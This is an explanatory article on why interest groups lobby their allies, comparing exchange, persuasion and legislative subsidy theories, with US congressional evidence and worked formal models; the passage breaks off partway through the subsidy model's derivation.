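# Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy and Information Provision

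## What lobbyists do and why their choice of targets is puzzling

Lobbying is the attempt to influence government decisions by communicating with the officials who make them, usually through a paid representative. Political scientists and economists have studied it for decades without agreeing on how it works. Legislative subsidy theory, one of the main accounts, holds that interest groups seldom convert opponents and gain influence chiefly by providing analysis, drafting and staff work to legislators who already agree with them. The theory takes its name from Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Rival theories treat lobbying as a trade of benefits or as persuasion. Which theory is right matters wherever lawmakers rely on outsiders for technical knowledge, as they do when they regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

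Most of the evidence comes from the United States. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) attributes this to the data available there. American law has required detailed disclosure of campaign money since the 1970s, and a 1995 act made lobbying figures public. Findings about Congress may not carry over to parliaments where the cabinet controls legislation and routinely consults interest groups.

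### How a bill moves through Congress

A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate both pass the same text and the president signs it. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. That member is its sponsor, and colleagues who sign on are cosponsors. Sponsors often look for cosponsors before introducing a bill to show that the idea has solid support, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's research agency, the Congressional Research Service. Cosponsorship is a public statement of agreement and need not involve any further work.

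The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject. Each committee receives far more bills in a two-year Congress than it can consider in detail, so the chair decides which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses from agencies, industries and citizens' groups give short statements and answer questions. At the markup, which is the decisive meeting, members propose and vote on changes to the text, and a majority can then vote to report the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely call a markup unless they expect to win the vote to report the bill.

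A reported bill is still not guaranteed a vote on the floor, where the whole chamber meets. In the House, leaders of the majority party control the schedule. They bring up most bills under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority to pass the bill. They usually bring up the rest under terms written for each bill. In the Senate, a single member can delay a bill, and ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes.

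A roll-call vote is one in which the chamber records how each member voted. Roll calls are public and easy to count, so they are a favourite measure of influence. But they come late in the process, and a legislator who wants to shape a bill has to act earlier, by drafting text, recruiting cosponsors, pressing the chair for a hearing or preparing amendments for markup. All of this takes effort, meaning the time, staff work and political capital that a legislator devotes to an issue beyond casting a vote.

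### Why staff time is scarce

Much of this work falls to staff. Personal staff work for one member. They follow every issue the member must vote on, advise on those votes, write speeches and deal with constituents. Committee staff work for the committee's leaders, specialise in its subjects, and do much of the drafting and negotiating over bills the chair has chosen to advance. Attorneys in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office help turn proposals that others bring them into legal language.

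*The Complexities of Lobbying*, a congressional fellow's account of working in a Senate office, describes the workload created by S. 3217, the financial reform bill of 2010. Senators filed 435 amendments, and the chamber voted on 50 of them in three weeks on the floor. The fellow had to write vote recommendations on amendments for the senator, with the arguments for and against. In the months before floor debate opened, banking committee staff agreed to add many uncontroversial amendments to the text. An office that had its amendment ready then could get it into the bill without a floor fight.

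Hall and Deardorff describe a legislator and staff as a small enterprise with a fixed budget of time, information and labour. Members care about several policies, and no office can do everything possible to advance them all. An aide who spends a week on one bill can't spend it on other work. Committee chairs have more staff for the subjects they control, but they also have to choose what to work on.

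In *Partners in Advocacy*, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) distinguish passive support, such as signing a colleague's letter or issuing a press release, from becoming a recognised leader on an issue. An official can passively support many causes with little effort, but can lead on only a few.

### What lobbyists bring

The word "lobbying" dates from about 1830, when representatives of interest groups waited in the lobbies outside American legislative chambers to catch members as they passed. Lester Milbrath's encyclopedia article *Lobbying* defines it as a communication to a government decision-maker, in the hope of influencing a decision, by someone other than a citizen acting on his or her own behalf. Under this definition, a farmer who writes to her senator for herself is not lobbying, but a farm association's representative who sends the same letter is.

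The legal category is narrower. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers professionals, whom the Congressional Research Service (2007) describes as people paid to lobby for an employer or client. Bombardini and Trebbi give the working threshold as more than one lobbying contact and more than 20 per cent of the person's time spent on lobbying for that client. They report that the number of registered federal lobbyists peaked at 14,825 in 2007 and had fallen to 11,654 by 2018. Those counts leave out people who stay under the threshold, even if they talk to legislators often.

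Lobbyists first seek access, the opportunity to make their case to legislators or their staff. Access does not guarantee influence, because a legislator may listen and then do what she had already planned to do.

A lobbyist, or the group behind the lobbyist, may bring money, information or labour. Money reaches politicians largely through political action committees (PACs), which collect contributions and pass them on to candidates within legal limits. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Lobbying budgets pay for salaries, offices and research, and none of the cash goes to legislators. Bombardini and Trebbi put federal lobbying expenditure at 3 to 3.5 billion dollars a year in the decade before they wrote, against 200 to 250 million a year in PAC donations to candidates. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing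 the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, find a smaller ratio, about five to one, because they add super PACs and similar groups to the election side. Either way, interest groups spend far more on lobbying officials than on contributing to their campaigns. Corporations and trade associations account for over 84 per cent of federal lobbying expenditure, and membership groups organised around an issue or ideology for about 2 per cent.

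Lobbyists give legislators several kinds of information. They may report what voters in a member's district think about an issue. They may also provide policy analysis, which covers what a proposal would do, what it would cost and how a similar law worked elsewhere. Political intelligence includes vote counts, procedure and what other players intend to do. For example, a bill's sponsor who learns on Monday that two committee members are wavering can act on that information before a markup on Wednesday.

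Labour is harder to see from outside because the work usually appears under the legislator's name. Lobbyists draft amendments, write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and help plan strategy. In practice, labour overlaps with information, because a good summary of a long report gives a legislator the facts and saves hours of reading.

Definitions of lobbying tend to centre on one or another of these resources. De Figueiredo and Richter limit the term to the transfer of information in private meetings, which excludes campaign money. Bombardini and Trebbi use it for influence through information "or other resources", including contributions and offers of employment. Readers comparing results across the field have to check which definition each study uses, because a test of whether "lobbying" works may be a test of contributions, of meetings, or of total spending.

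AI policy depends heavily on technical information. An AI risk finding is a test result, incident report or assessment offered as evidence of how dangerous an AI system is. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed six of the ten stages of a simulated attack on a company's network. To judge that result, a legislator needs to know how closely the simulation resembled a defended network, whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, how much they helped it, and how a moderately skilled person would have scored. An aide who covers many subjects for one member seldom has the training or time to work this out alone. The people who can explain the result often work for the developer or for a group that wants the developer regulated.

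### The puzzle of lobbying friends

Around 1960, several American scholars studied what lobbyists did day to day. For *U.S. Senators and Their World* (1960), Donald Matthews interviewed 109 senators, staff members, lobbyists and journalists in 1956. One senator told him that a lobbyist could explain in half an hour what would take the senator hours to learn by reading. Matthews called this kind of help "backstopping".

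Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter studied tariff politics in *American Business and Public Policy* (1963), covering the attitudes of businessmen, eight local communities, pressure groups and Congress. They found that people in business and the staffs of pressure groups mostly kept in contact with those who agreed with them. In Hall and Deardorff's summary, lobbyists concentrated on their strong supporters, the legislators whose views they least needed to change. Bauer and his colleagues described lobbyists as "service bureaus" for those legislators, or as adjuncts to their staffs, and thought lobbyists' reputation for persuasive power was more propaganda than fact.

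Milbrath reached a similar view by asking the lobbyists themselves. For *The Washington Lobbyists* (1963) he interviewed 114 of the 614 people who had registered as lobbyists with Washington addresses in the first half of 1956, as well as 38 members of Congress and their staff. The retrospective *Lester Milbrath's 'The Washington Lobbyists', Fifty Years On* explains his reasoning that officials act on their perceptions of the political world, so anyone who wants to change a decision must change a perception, which only communication can do. But each official has a "perceptual screen" that keeps out unwelcome messages, and can also refuse a lobbyist access. Lobbying known opponents was therefore "both painful and thought to be a waste of time", and most lobbyists did not bother. They talked to people who were ready to listen, and mainly reinforced what those people already believed. Milbrath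 concluded that lobbying had little effect on policy, and in his encyclopedia article he ranked its influence below that of voters' wishes, the urgings of fellow officials and officials' own political philosophy.

These studies support the finding about contact better than the conclusion about influence. Milbrath could sample only people who had registered under a 1946 law, and those lists missed many of the people trying to affect federal policy. The legislators he interviewed had an obvious reason to deny that lobbyists swayed them. Later critics thought him naive, and two of them, Burdett Loomis and Allan Cigler, complained of a "Boy Scout-like picture" of the profession. But when De Figueiredo and Richter reviewed the research half a century later, they found broad agreement that lobbyists approach allies and leave staunch enemies alone, although they also found evidence of lobbying aimed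 at legislators in the middle. The political scientist Lee Drutman similarly said of current practice, in WNYC Studios' *How Corporate Lobbying Influences Lawmakers*, that most lobbying consists of finding likely allies and supplying them with arguments and legislative language.

Here and below, an ally is a legislator who already shares the group's policy objective. If lobbying exists to change minds, time spent with allies looks wasted. Suppose a bill needs eleven votes in a committee of 21 members, of whom nine favour it, eight oppose it and four are uncommitted. A lobbyist who spends the week with the nine supporters still has nine votes at the end, while a week with the four uncommitted members might produce the two that are missing. Even an hour with an opponent who is unlikely to be persuaded seems more useful than an hour with someone whose vote is safe.

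Ignorance does not explain lobbyists' choice of targets. Lobbyists often used to work in the offices they now lobby, they deal with the same people year after year, and their clients pay them well to win. They also know who their allies are. Mahoney and Baumgartner cite a survey from the late 1990s in which 83 per cent of lobbyists could name a congressional committee that supported their position on an issue, and 64 per cent could name a hostile one.

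Clients have not behaved as though lobbying were useless, either. Federal lobbying expenditure roughly doubled from 1.5 billion dollars in 1998, and Bombardini and Trebbi find that it stayed at the higher level for a decade. This is weak evidence of influence, since organisations can waste money for years, but it makes the mid-century verdict harder to accept. Bombardini and Trebbi also note that firms often lobby to defeat a proposal and keep the law as it is. Researchers who look only for changed laws will miss that kind of success.

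There are several competing explanations for why groups lobby their allies. Milbrath's was that only allies will listen. Exchange theory holds that groups trade contributions or other benefits for votes, access or effort, so time spent with a friend may be part of a bargain. LegBranch's *Connections are the currency of Washington lobbyists* makes a milder claim, that a donation mostly maintains a relationship and does not buy a particular policy. Persuasion theory holds that groups change legislators' positions by giving them information that alters their beliefs, which would seem to favour lobbying uncommitted members. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, tried to reconcile persuasion with the evidence by arguing that groups sometimes lobby friends to stop the other side from winning them over. Legislative subsidy theory drops the assumption that lobbyists are trying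 to change anyone's mind. It holds that their allies already want to act but lack the time and staff, and that lobbyists supply some of both.

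## Lobbying as trade and lobbying as persuasion

In exchange theory, interest groups give legislators the money they need to win elections, and legislators grant the groups subsidies, exemptions and favourable rules in return. Hall and Deardorff trace the theory to scholars such as the economist George Stigler, who saw interest groups as opportunists trying to capture public authority. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, much economic research on lobbying has followed this theory, while political scientists and sociologists have more often studied the role of information.

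Some patterns of giving fit the theory well. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) report in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that party leaders, committee chairs and members of powerful committees raise substantially more than their colleagues. PACs with an economic interest also match their gifts to a candidate's chance of winning, while individual donors and ideological PACs do not. A donor who only wanted to support a like-minded candidate would have less reason to care about the candidate's legislative power or chance of winning.

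### How an unwritten deal could hold

American law forbids paying for a vote, so neither a legislator nor an interest group can go to court if the other breaks a promise to trade money for a vote. Whoever goes first therefore risks getting nothing in return. Both can foresee this, so it is not obvious why either would go first.

Snyder (1992), in *Long-Term Investing in Politicians; Or, Give Early, Give Often*, answers that the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. As Hall and Deardorff summarise it, groups invest in politicians over many years, and trust, reputation and the prospect of future trades keep both sides honest. Suppose a group gives a legislator 1,000 dollars a year for a favour that costs her 600 dollars' worth of trouble. She gains 400 dollars a year by keeping the bargain. If she takes the money and does nothing, she gains 1,000 dollars once and the group never gives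 again. Keeping the bargain is therefore worthwhile if she expects the relationship to last at least two and a half years.

The same arithmetic shows where such deals should fail. A legislator about to retire has no future payments to lose. And if the favour cost her 950 dollars, she would gain only 50 dollars a year, so keeping her word would be worthwhile only if she expected the relationship to last 20 years. Shelef shows formally in *Relational Influence Buying* that some favours cannot be enforced even though they would benefit both sides. Hall and Deardorff cite work by Nolan McCarty and Lawrence Rothenberg, who doubt that either side can credibly commit to a long alliance when short-term incentives work against it.

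In *Political Quid Pro Quo Agreements*, Großer, Reuben and Tymula tested the idea in a laboratory. Each group had two candidates, one rich voter with 130 points and three poor voters with 10 points each. The rich voter could give money to the candidates, who then stood for election by proposing tax rates for redistributing income. Poor voters were the majority, so a candidate who alone proposed a low tax would expect to lose. The rich voter's money could work only if both candidates kept taxes low, and nothing obliged them to. When the players met once, the money never bought lower taxes. When they played repeatedly, redistribution fell substantially in about 40 per cent of groups, although the rich voter did not always make a profit. Repeated dealings can therefore sometimes substitute for a contract. The players faced no journalists, prosecutors or party leaders, and the experiment can't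 show how often real deals succeed.

### The price of a vote

Stratmann (1998), in *The Market for Congressional Votes*, proposed a different safeguard, in which a group can pay something before the vote and more afterwards, once it has seen what the legislator did. He found that PAC contributions rose in the weeks around elections and around legislative events that mattered to the PACs. Farm groups gave shortly before important votes on farm bills and selectively afterwards. In Hall and Deardorff's account of his estimates, a vote was associated with an extra $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and an extra $130 during the 1990 bill.

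These sums look far too low to buy votes. At 180 dollars each, fifty votes would cost 9,000 dollars, and any organised opponent of farm subsidies could have outbid the farmers. Hall and Deardorff remark that legislators were "not so much selling their votes as giving them away". A defender of exchange theory could reply that the 180 dollars was only the last instalment of a larger price, paid over years of giving. But the PACs could also have been thanking legislators for votes they would have cast anyway.

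The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. Ansolabehere and colleagues illustrated the puzzle with the sugar subsidy. The House kept the subsidy in 1985 by 267 votes to 146, and Stratmann had estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions. If he was right, 192,000 dollars bought more than 5 billion dollars in benefits over five years. Returns that high should attract far more money, yet the average PAC contribution was 1,700 dollars, when the law allowed 10,000 dollars per candidate over a two-year election cycle, and 40 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had no PAC. Ansolabehere and colleagues also found that only one in four earlier studies supported the claim that contributions buy votes. They concluded that most giving is a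 form of political participation rather than an investment.

Sugar also provides some of the strongest recent evidence on the other side. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian (2023), in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, compared votes on two similar amendments to cut back the sugar programme. The 2013 amendment failed narrowly, by 206 to 221. The industry then raised its contributions to sitting members by more than half after inflation, and the 2018 amendment failed by 137 to 278. They compared each district with itself, which removes the influence of anything that stayed constant there, such as a long-standing local sugar industry. They estimated, from the 93 districts whose vote changed, that a representative with no sugar money had a probability of about 0.75 of voting for reform, and one with 15,500 dollars had a probability of about 0.20.

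This is a more believable price than 180 dollars, but the method cannot control for other things that changed between the two votes. In 32 districts, a new member opposed reform after a predecessor had supported it. The industry's contributions in those districts rose by about 300 per cent, perhaps because it already knew the newcomers were friendly. That can't be the whole explanation, since Grier and colleagues found the same effect among the 53 members who switched sides between the votes. But the industry also lobbied more. Candy companies, which pay more for sugar because of the programme, spent nearly as much on lobbying as sugar interests in 2013, but by 2018 sugar interests outspent them by almost two to one. Some of the apparent effect of contributions may have come from lobbyists' arguments or practical help.

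If groups are buying votes, they should spend most on legislators whose votes they might change. *Do Campaign Contributions from Farmers Influence Agricultural Policy?*, a study of a 2008 vote on cotton subsidies, found roughly this pattern. Farmers and agricultural PACs gave most to legislators with an average cotton-farming constituency, who had no overwhelming local reason to support the subsidy and no strong reason to oppose it. But Hall and Deardorff cite several other studies in which PACs gave most to legislators who already agreed with them.

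### Paying for time

Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, argued that contributions buy legislators' involvement rather than their votes. A supporter will vote the group's way without a contribution, but she may not spend a week negotiating over amendments. They argued that researchers should therefore look for the effect of money in committee, where members have more room to shape a bill. Using data from three House committees, they found solid support for the claim that money affected how much members took part. They also found members more responsive to organised business interests in their districts than to unorganised voters, even when those voters had strong views on a prominent issue.

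The theory explains why a PAC would give to its friends and why studies of floor votes so often find no effect from contributions. It does not solve the enforcement problem, though, because an ally can take the money and then work on something else. The typical contribution is also too small to buy much of a legislator's time. Hall and Deardorff put the median PAC contribution, excluding zeros, at well under 1,000 dollars, and a legislator receives thousands of contributions in an election cycle.

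A contribution might still help a donor get a meeting. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* with a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem that donors and legislators choose each other. CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013 it emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. The offices belonged to all but one of the House members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill. All the prospective visitors had given money to political campaigns. The researchers grouped similar offices in threes. In each group, the email to one randomly chosen office described the visitors as campaign donors, and the emails to the other two described them as constituents. Neither version named the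 candidates the visitors had supported.

About half the offices agreed to a meeting, whichever email they received. When the email identified the visitors as donors, however, 12.5 per cent of offices provided the member of Congress or the chief of staff, against 2.4 per cent when it called them constituents. The figures for all senior officials, down to legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff, were 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain because only eight of 64 offices provided a member or chief of staff for donors, and three of 127 did so for constituents, but chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

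Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the word "donor" worked. Offices may have hoped for a contribution, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. The experiment also provides little evidence about influence on policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and the bill never came to a vote. The experiment is good evidence that money can help people get a hearing from senior officials, which is a weaker claim than that money buys votes.

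### Why legislators listen to groups

Persuasion theory holds that lobbying works through what people say once they have access. The political scientist John Mark Hansen developed one version in *Gaining Access* (1991), a study of Congress and the farm lobby from 1919 to 1981. In Hall and Deardorff's summary, he argues that legislators want re-election but are often unsure which positions will help them win it. Some groups know more about voters' views than a political party does, so legislators listen to them.

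When a legislator from a rural district has to vote on crop price supports, a farm organisation with a branch in every county can tell her how growers will react, which her party may not know. The organisation can influence her vote by choosing what to report about her constituents and what to leave out, without paying or threatening her.

That choice creates the theory's main difficulty, because a lobbyist who wants a yes vote has a reason to claim that voters want one too, even if they don't. Economists use formal models of persuasion, called signalling models, to work out when a legislator should believe someone with an obvious reason to mislead her.

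### When a biased message is believable

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her voters favour a bill. She suffers 100 points of political damage if she votes against their wishes. A lobbyist knows what the voters want, but he gains 50 points if she votes yes, whatever they think. Without further information she votes no, because her expected damage is 40 points from a no vote and 60 from a yes vote.

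If the lobbyist can talk to her for free and she cannot check what he says, he will claim that voters support the bill whether or not they do. She learns nothing from his claim, so her estimate stays at 40 per cent and she still votes no.

A cost of lobbying can make a lobbyist more credible, but only if it discourages false claims more than true ones. Suppose a lobbyist tells a legislator that voters favour a bill. If reaching her costs him 10 points and she would believe him, he will pay whether or not the claim is true. But suppose a law that voters dislike would probably not last, so that a yes vote is worth only 20 points to him when they oppose the bill. If lobbying cost 30 points, he would lobby only when they support it, and she could believe him completely. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) describes an earlier model by Scott Ainsworth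 that works this way.

Rasmusen's own model relies on the risk that the legislator will check the lobbyist's claim. As before, the lobbyist gains 50 points from any yes vote and loses 10 by lobbying, but the legislator can now give up 20 points to find out what her voters want. If she never checked, he would always bluff, but constant checking would stop him from bluffing and so waste her effort. Instead, he bluffs and she checks some of the time, at rates that leave each of them indifferent between their options.

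Let *p* be the chance that voters favour the bill, *L* the damage from a wrong vote and *c* the cost of checking. When voters oppose the bill, the lobbyist bluffs with probability *pc* / [(1 − *p*)(*L* − *c*)], which here is one in six. The legislator checks a lobbied claim with probability 1 − *k*/*b*, where *k* is his cost of lobbying and *b* his gain from a yes vote. Here that is 80 per cent. Over 300 such bills, the averages are:

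| What voters want | Bills | Lobbied | Checked | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill | 120 | 120 | 96 | 120 |
| No bill | 180 | 30 | 24 | 6 |

When the lobbyist appears, his claim is true 120 times out of 150, so her estimate rises from 40 to 80 per cent. If she trusts him, she has a 20 per cent risk of losing 100 points, an expected loss of 20 points, which is exactly what she would lose by checking. A bluff gives him a 20 per cent chance of gaining 50 points, an expected gain of 10 points, which is exactly what he gives up to lobby. She votes against her voters' wishes on 6 bills, compared with 120 if she had voted no on everything.

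Whether the voters gain depends on what the legislator would have done without the lobbyist. If she would have looked into every bill herself, at 20 points of effort each, she would have made no mistakes, so the lobbyist saves her work but leads to a few wrong votes. Making lobbying more expensive doesn't prevent these mistakes. If it cost him 25 points, she would need to check only half the time to keep him from bluffing more often, and 15 of his 30 bluffs would succeed. If the effort of checking rose above 50 points, half the damage of a wrong vote, she would no longer act on an unchecked claim, and this pattern of lobbying would end.

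Lobbyists may also care about their reputations. Rasmusen describes a 1992 model by David Austen-Smith and John Wright in which lobbyists suffer a penalty if the legislator catches them lying. With a penalty of 100 points in the example above, the legislator would need to check only about 27 per cent of the time, rather than 80 per cent, to make bluffing unprofitable. Austen-Smith and Wright's model has two opposing lobbyists, and it implies that lobbying brings decisions closer to what voters want on average, though it sometimes leads to mistakes.

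### Lobbying a friend to cancel out an opponent

Two years later Austen-Smith and Wright used the same kind of reasoning to explain why groups lobby their friends. Suppose a senator leans towards an environmental group's position, and an industry lobbyist visits her with evidence that the group's bill would close a factory in her state. If the group stays away, she hears only one side and may change her mind. So the group sends its own lobbyist to challenge the evidence. If this counteractive lobbying works, she votes as she originally intended.

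The model predicts that lobbying should be heaviest when a legislator is uncommitted, with around a 50 per cent chance of supporting the group, because a visit is worth making only if she might change her position. If she is 95 per cent certain to support the group, the industry has little reason to approach her, and the group has little to counteract. If she is 60 per cent likely to support it, both sides have a reason to visit. Hall and Deardorff point out that a group should therefore lobby its weak allies less than uncommitted legislators and no more than its weak opponents, and should leave its strongest allies alone. But the surveys and interviews they cite suggest that lobbyists approach uncommitted legislators infrequently. Counteractive lobbying can explain some visits to allies, but not the long hours lobbyists spend with a bill's most committed supporters.

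### What the two theories leave unexplained

Exchange theory has most trouble explaining groups that have nothing obvious to trade. Hall and Deardorff cite the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group. Few such groups have a PAC, and many lack a membership large enough to threaten a legislator at the polls. Congressional offices still invite them to testify, give them considerable access and sometimes seek them out. Exchange theory could count information as what these groups trade for access, but it would then be a version of the persuasion theory, because it would rely on information to explain their access.

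The trade model may describe some groups better than others. Großer and colleagues cite figures showing that only a fifth of interest groups had both a PAC and a lobbyist, but that these groups supplied 86 per cent of PAC contributions. Even for wealthy groups, a model of one donor and one politician leaves out their allies and opponents. Mahoney and Baumgartner found that officials responded to the overall structure of a conflict, not to the resources of individual lobbying groups.

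Persuasion theory explains the think tanks better, since a group without money can still have useful information. But the theory is harder to test. Bombardini and Trebbi note that researchers can count contributions far more easily than they can observe what someone said in a meeting or how biased it was. Finding little evidence of persuasion therefore doesn't count much against the theory.

A more serious objection, from Hall and Deardorff, is that an uncommitted legislator can already consult colleagues, party leaders, committee reports, White House staff, opinion polls and the people she meets in her district, so it is unclear how much a lobbyist's signal adds. If she only has to vote yes or no, a short recommendation from a trusted colleague may be enough. But lobbyists also supply long policy analyses, reports and detailed testimony, which are more useful to a legislator who has already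 chosen a side and has to write and defend an amendment.

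## Lobbying as help to allies: the legislative subsidy model

Hall and Deardorff built their theory around that legislator. If a lobbyist who shares her aim helps with the amendment, she gets more done on something they both already wanted. He doesn't have to change her mind or pay her.

The idea first appeared in Deardorff and Hall's working paper *Explaining the Role of Interest Groups in United States Trade Policy*, as an alternative to economic models in which industries in effect buy the trade policy they want. In *Lobbying for the Public Interest*, Hall and Miler (2001) then applied it to legislators who challenge or defend the decisions of government agencies. They wrote that lobbyists "give grants" rather than trade or persuade.

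Their case shows how much knowledge such work can take. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. A member of Congress who wanted to contest the smog limit had to judge whether 0.08 parts per million of ozone would protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and which other limit the medical evidence might support. Hall and Miler thought a member could not answer such questions on her own. Health groups and industry associations employed people who worked on them full time.

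### Five assumptions

The 2006 model rests on five assumptions:

1. A legislator who wants much influence over a policy has to put effort into it. Besides writing bills and amendments, she may build coalitions, negotiate compromises or obstruct what she dislikes.
2. Her time, staff and information are scarce, even if she chairs a committee.
3. She cares about several policies at once, partly from conviction and partly because different voters at home care about different things.
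4. She cares about some policies more than others. One member may put wider health insurance ahead of higher crop prices, and another may do the reverse.
5. Lobbyists are specialists compared with legislators. A lobbyist follows a few issues and has more experience, expertise and time to spend on each.

None of these is controversial, and most follow from what the first section said about congressional offices. The lobbyist has time and knowledge to spare on one issue but can't introduce a bill, question a witness or bargain with a committee chair as a colleague, while the legislator can do all of that but doesn't have enough time.

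A further assumption is easier to dispute. For most of the article, Hall and Deardorff assume that lobbying does not change what the legislator wants. They relax this assumption later to explain the fights over close votes that newspapers cover heavily.

### More hours, same priorities

Economists explain a shopper's choices by what she likes and what she can afford. Hall and Deardorff treat a legislator the same way, with hours of effort in place of money and progress on policies in place of goods. "Progress" may mean moving a policy closer to what she wants, making such a change more likely, or delaying a change for the worse. In the exchange and persuasion theories, lobbyists change what she likes, either by making a position more rewarding or by changing her beliefs about it. In subsidy theory, they change how much progress she can make with the hours she has.

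Hall and Deardorff's model resembles an older one in Denzau and Munger's *Legislators and Interest Groups* (1986), where legislators also ration their effort and organised groups offer campaign contributions to attract some of it. The older model keeps the amount of effort available to a legislator fixed, whereas Hall and Deardorff let lobbyists increase it.

Lobbyists increase an allied legislator's capacity to work on an issue by supplying labour, policy analysis and political intelligence. Hall and Miler's examples of labour include drafting, and collecting colleagues' signatures on letters to an agency. The basic model leaves out information about what voters think, because it can change the position a legislator wants to take.

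A legislator could get some of this help from executive agencies, constituents or Congress's own research staff, but Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists are more useful. Lobbyists work for such a wide range of causes that she can usually find one who shares her aim. They will also do specific tasks for her and shape the material to promote the cause. A neutral research service will explain both sides of an amendment, but it won't write her a speech in favour of it or tell her which colleagues are wavering.

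How much the lobbyist gains depends on the form of the help. Suppose he supplies material for a floor speech the legislator had already decided to give, saving her staff a day's work. This is a simple grant, because she receives it no matter how much work she puts in. Her staff may spend the free day on the same issue, or just as easily on something the lobbyist doesn't care about.

Now suppose the lobbyist brings the legislator a good idea for an amendment. She likes it and tells an aide to drop what he is doing, work out the details with the lobbyist, write a speech and look for support among colleagues. This is a matching grant, because the lobbyist can contribute only as much as the office's own work allows. Hall and Deardorff consider it a more realistic description of lobbying than the simple grant. Unlike the simple grant, it takes the aide away from other work, probably on something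 low on the legislator's list of priorities. Their worry about equal representation starts with that neglected work.

### The model in symbols

The article's appendix puts this into a standard model of consumer choice. The legislator's satisfaction, *U*, is

U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the caret marks a power. *A* is progress on the lobbyist's issue and *O* is progress on all her other issues. The weight *w* measures how much she cares about the lobbyist's issue. The parameter ρ (rho), which is less than 1, describes how willing she is to accept progress on one in place of progress on the other.

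The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), is easier to work with than ρ. When σ is high, the legislator readily moves work to whichever issue has become easier to advance, but when it is low, she keeps her issues in rough balance even if one of them becomes much easier.

She has *E* hours. An hour on other issues produces one unit of progress there, and an hour on the lobbyist's issue produces *r* units, so *r* measures how productive her office is on that issue. The lobbyist can add a fixed number of hours, *G*, as a simple grant, or he can add *m* hours for every hour she spends, as a matching grant. The model uses one or the other, so either *G* or *m* is always zero. Her choices then have to satisfy

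O + pA ≤ I, where p = 1/[r(1 + m)] and I = E + G/(1 + m)

Here *p* is the price of a unit of progress on the lobbyist's issue, measured in hours of effort, and *I* is the legislator's whole budget, including any simple grant. A simple grant raises *I*, as a gift of cash raises a shopper's income. A matching grant lowers *p*, as a discount would. Neither grant changes *w* or ρ, which formalizes the claim that lobbying changes a legislator's budget constraint but not her preferences.

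Two results tell the lobbyist what he gets for an hour of his time. For a simple grant, equation A.9 in the appendix gives the extra progress per hour as

A₀/I₀

where *A*₀ is her progress on the issue before any help and *I*₀ is her budget at that point. When *r* is 1, this is simply the share of her time that she already gives to the issue. A legislator who spends 30 per cent of her time on clean air will in effect put 30 per cent of any gift into clean air. This result depends on a technical assumption that her priorities keep the same proportions as her budget grows.

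For a small matching grant, equation A.12 gives the extra progress per lobbyist hour as

A₀/I₀ + rσ(O₀/I₀)

where *O*₀ is her progress on other issues before any help. The first term is the return on a simple grant. The second comes from the discount, which draws some of her own hours away from other issues. Since that term is positive for anyone who works on other issues at all, an hour of matched help brings the lobbyist more than an hour given freely.

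### Two allies with 100 hours each

Suppose two allies each have 100 hours and differ only in how much the lobbyist's issue matters to them. With *r* = 1 and σ = 2, each spends a share *w*/(*w* + *p*) of her hours on the issue, where *w* is the weight she gives it and *p* is 1 before the lobbyist helps. The strong ally has a weight of 4 and spends 80 hours on the issue, while the weak ally has a weight of 1/4 and spends 20.

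| | Strong ally (*w* = 4) | Weak ally (*w* = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress without help | 80 | 20 |
| Gain from a simple grant of 10 hours | 8 | 2 |
| Gain per lobbyist hour, simple grant | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gain from a 10 per cent match | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| Lobbyist hours used by the match | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Gain per lobbyist hour, match | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With the simple grant, each ally accepts ten hours of work and then cuts back her own. The strong ally goes from 80 hours to 78, so the issue receives 88. The weak ally goes from 20 hours to 12 and uses the eight hours she saved for other things, so the issue receives only 22. A lobbyist who can give only simple grants should give them to the strong ally.

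The arithmetic also shows a weakness in modeling lobbying as a simple grant, which treats an hour of the lobbyist's work as a perfect substitute for an hour of the legislator's. If the lobbyist gave the weak ally more than 25 hours, she would stop working on the issue and leave it to him, even though the first assumption was that progress requires her own effort.

Under the match, the lobbyist adds one hour for every ten an ally spends on the issue, so a unit of progress takes about 0.91 hours of her own time instead of 1. The strong ally raises her own time from 80 hours to 81.5, and the lobbyist adds 8.1. The weak ally raises hers from 20 to 21.6, and the lobbyist adds 2.2. Each ally takes about an hour and a half from her other issues, which neither did when the help came as a simple grant.

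### When the weaker ally is the better investment

The last row of the table reverses the ranking. An hour of matched help produces more progress through the weak ally than through the strong one. This is no accident of the numbers. When *r* is 1, and *a* is the share of her time that an ally already gives to the issue, equation A.12 becomes

a + σ(1 − a)

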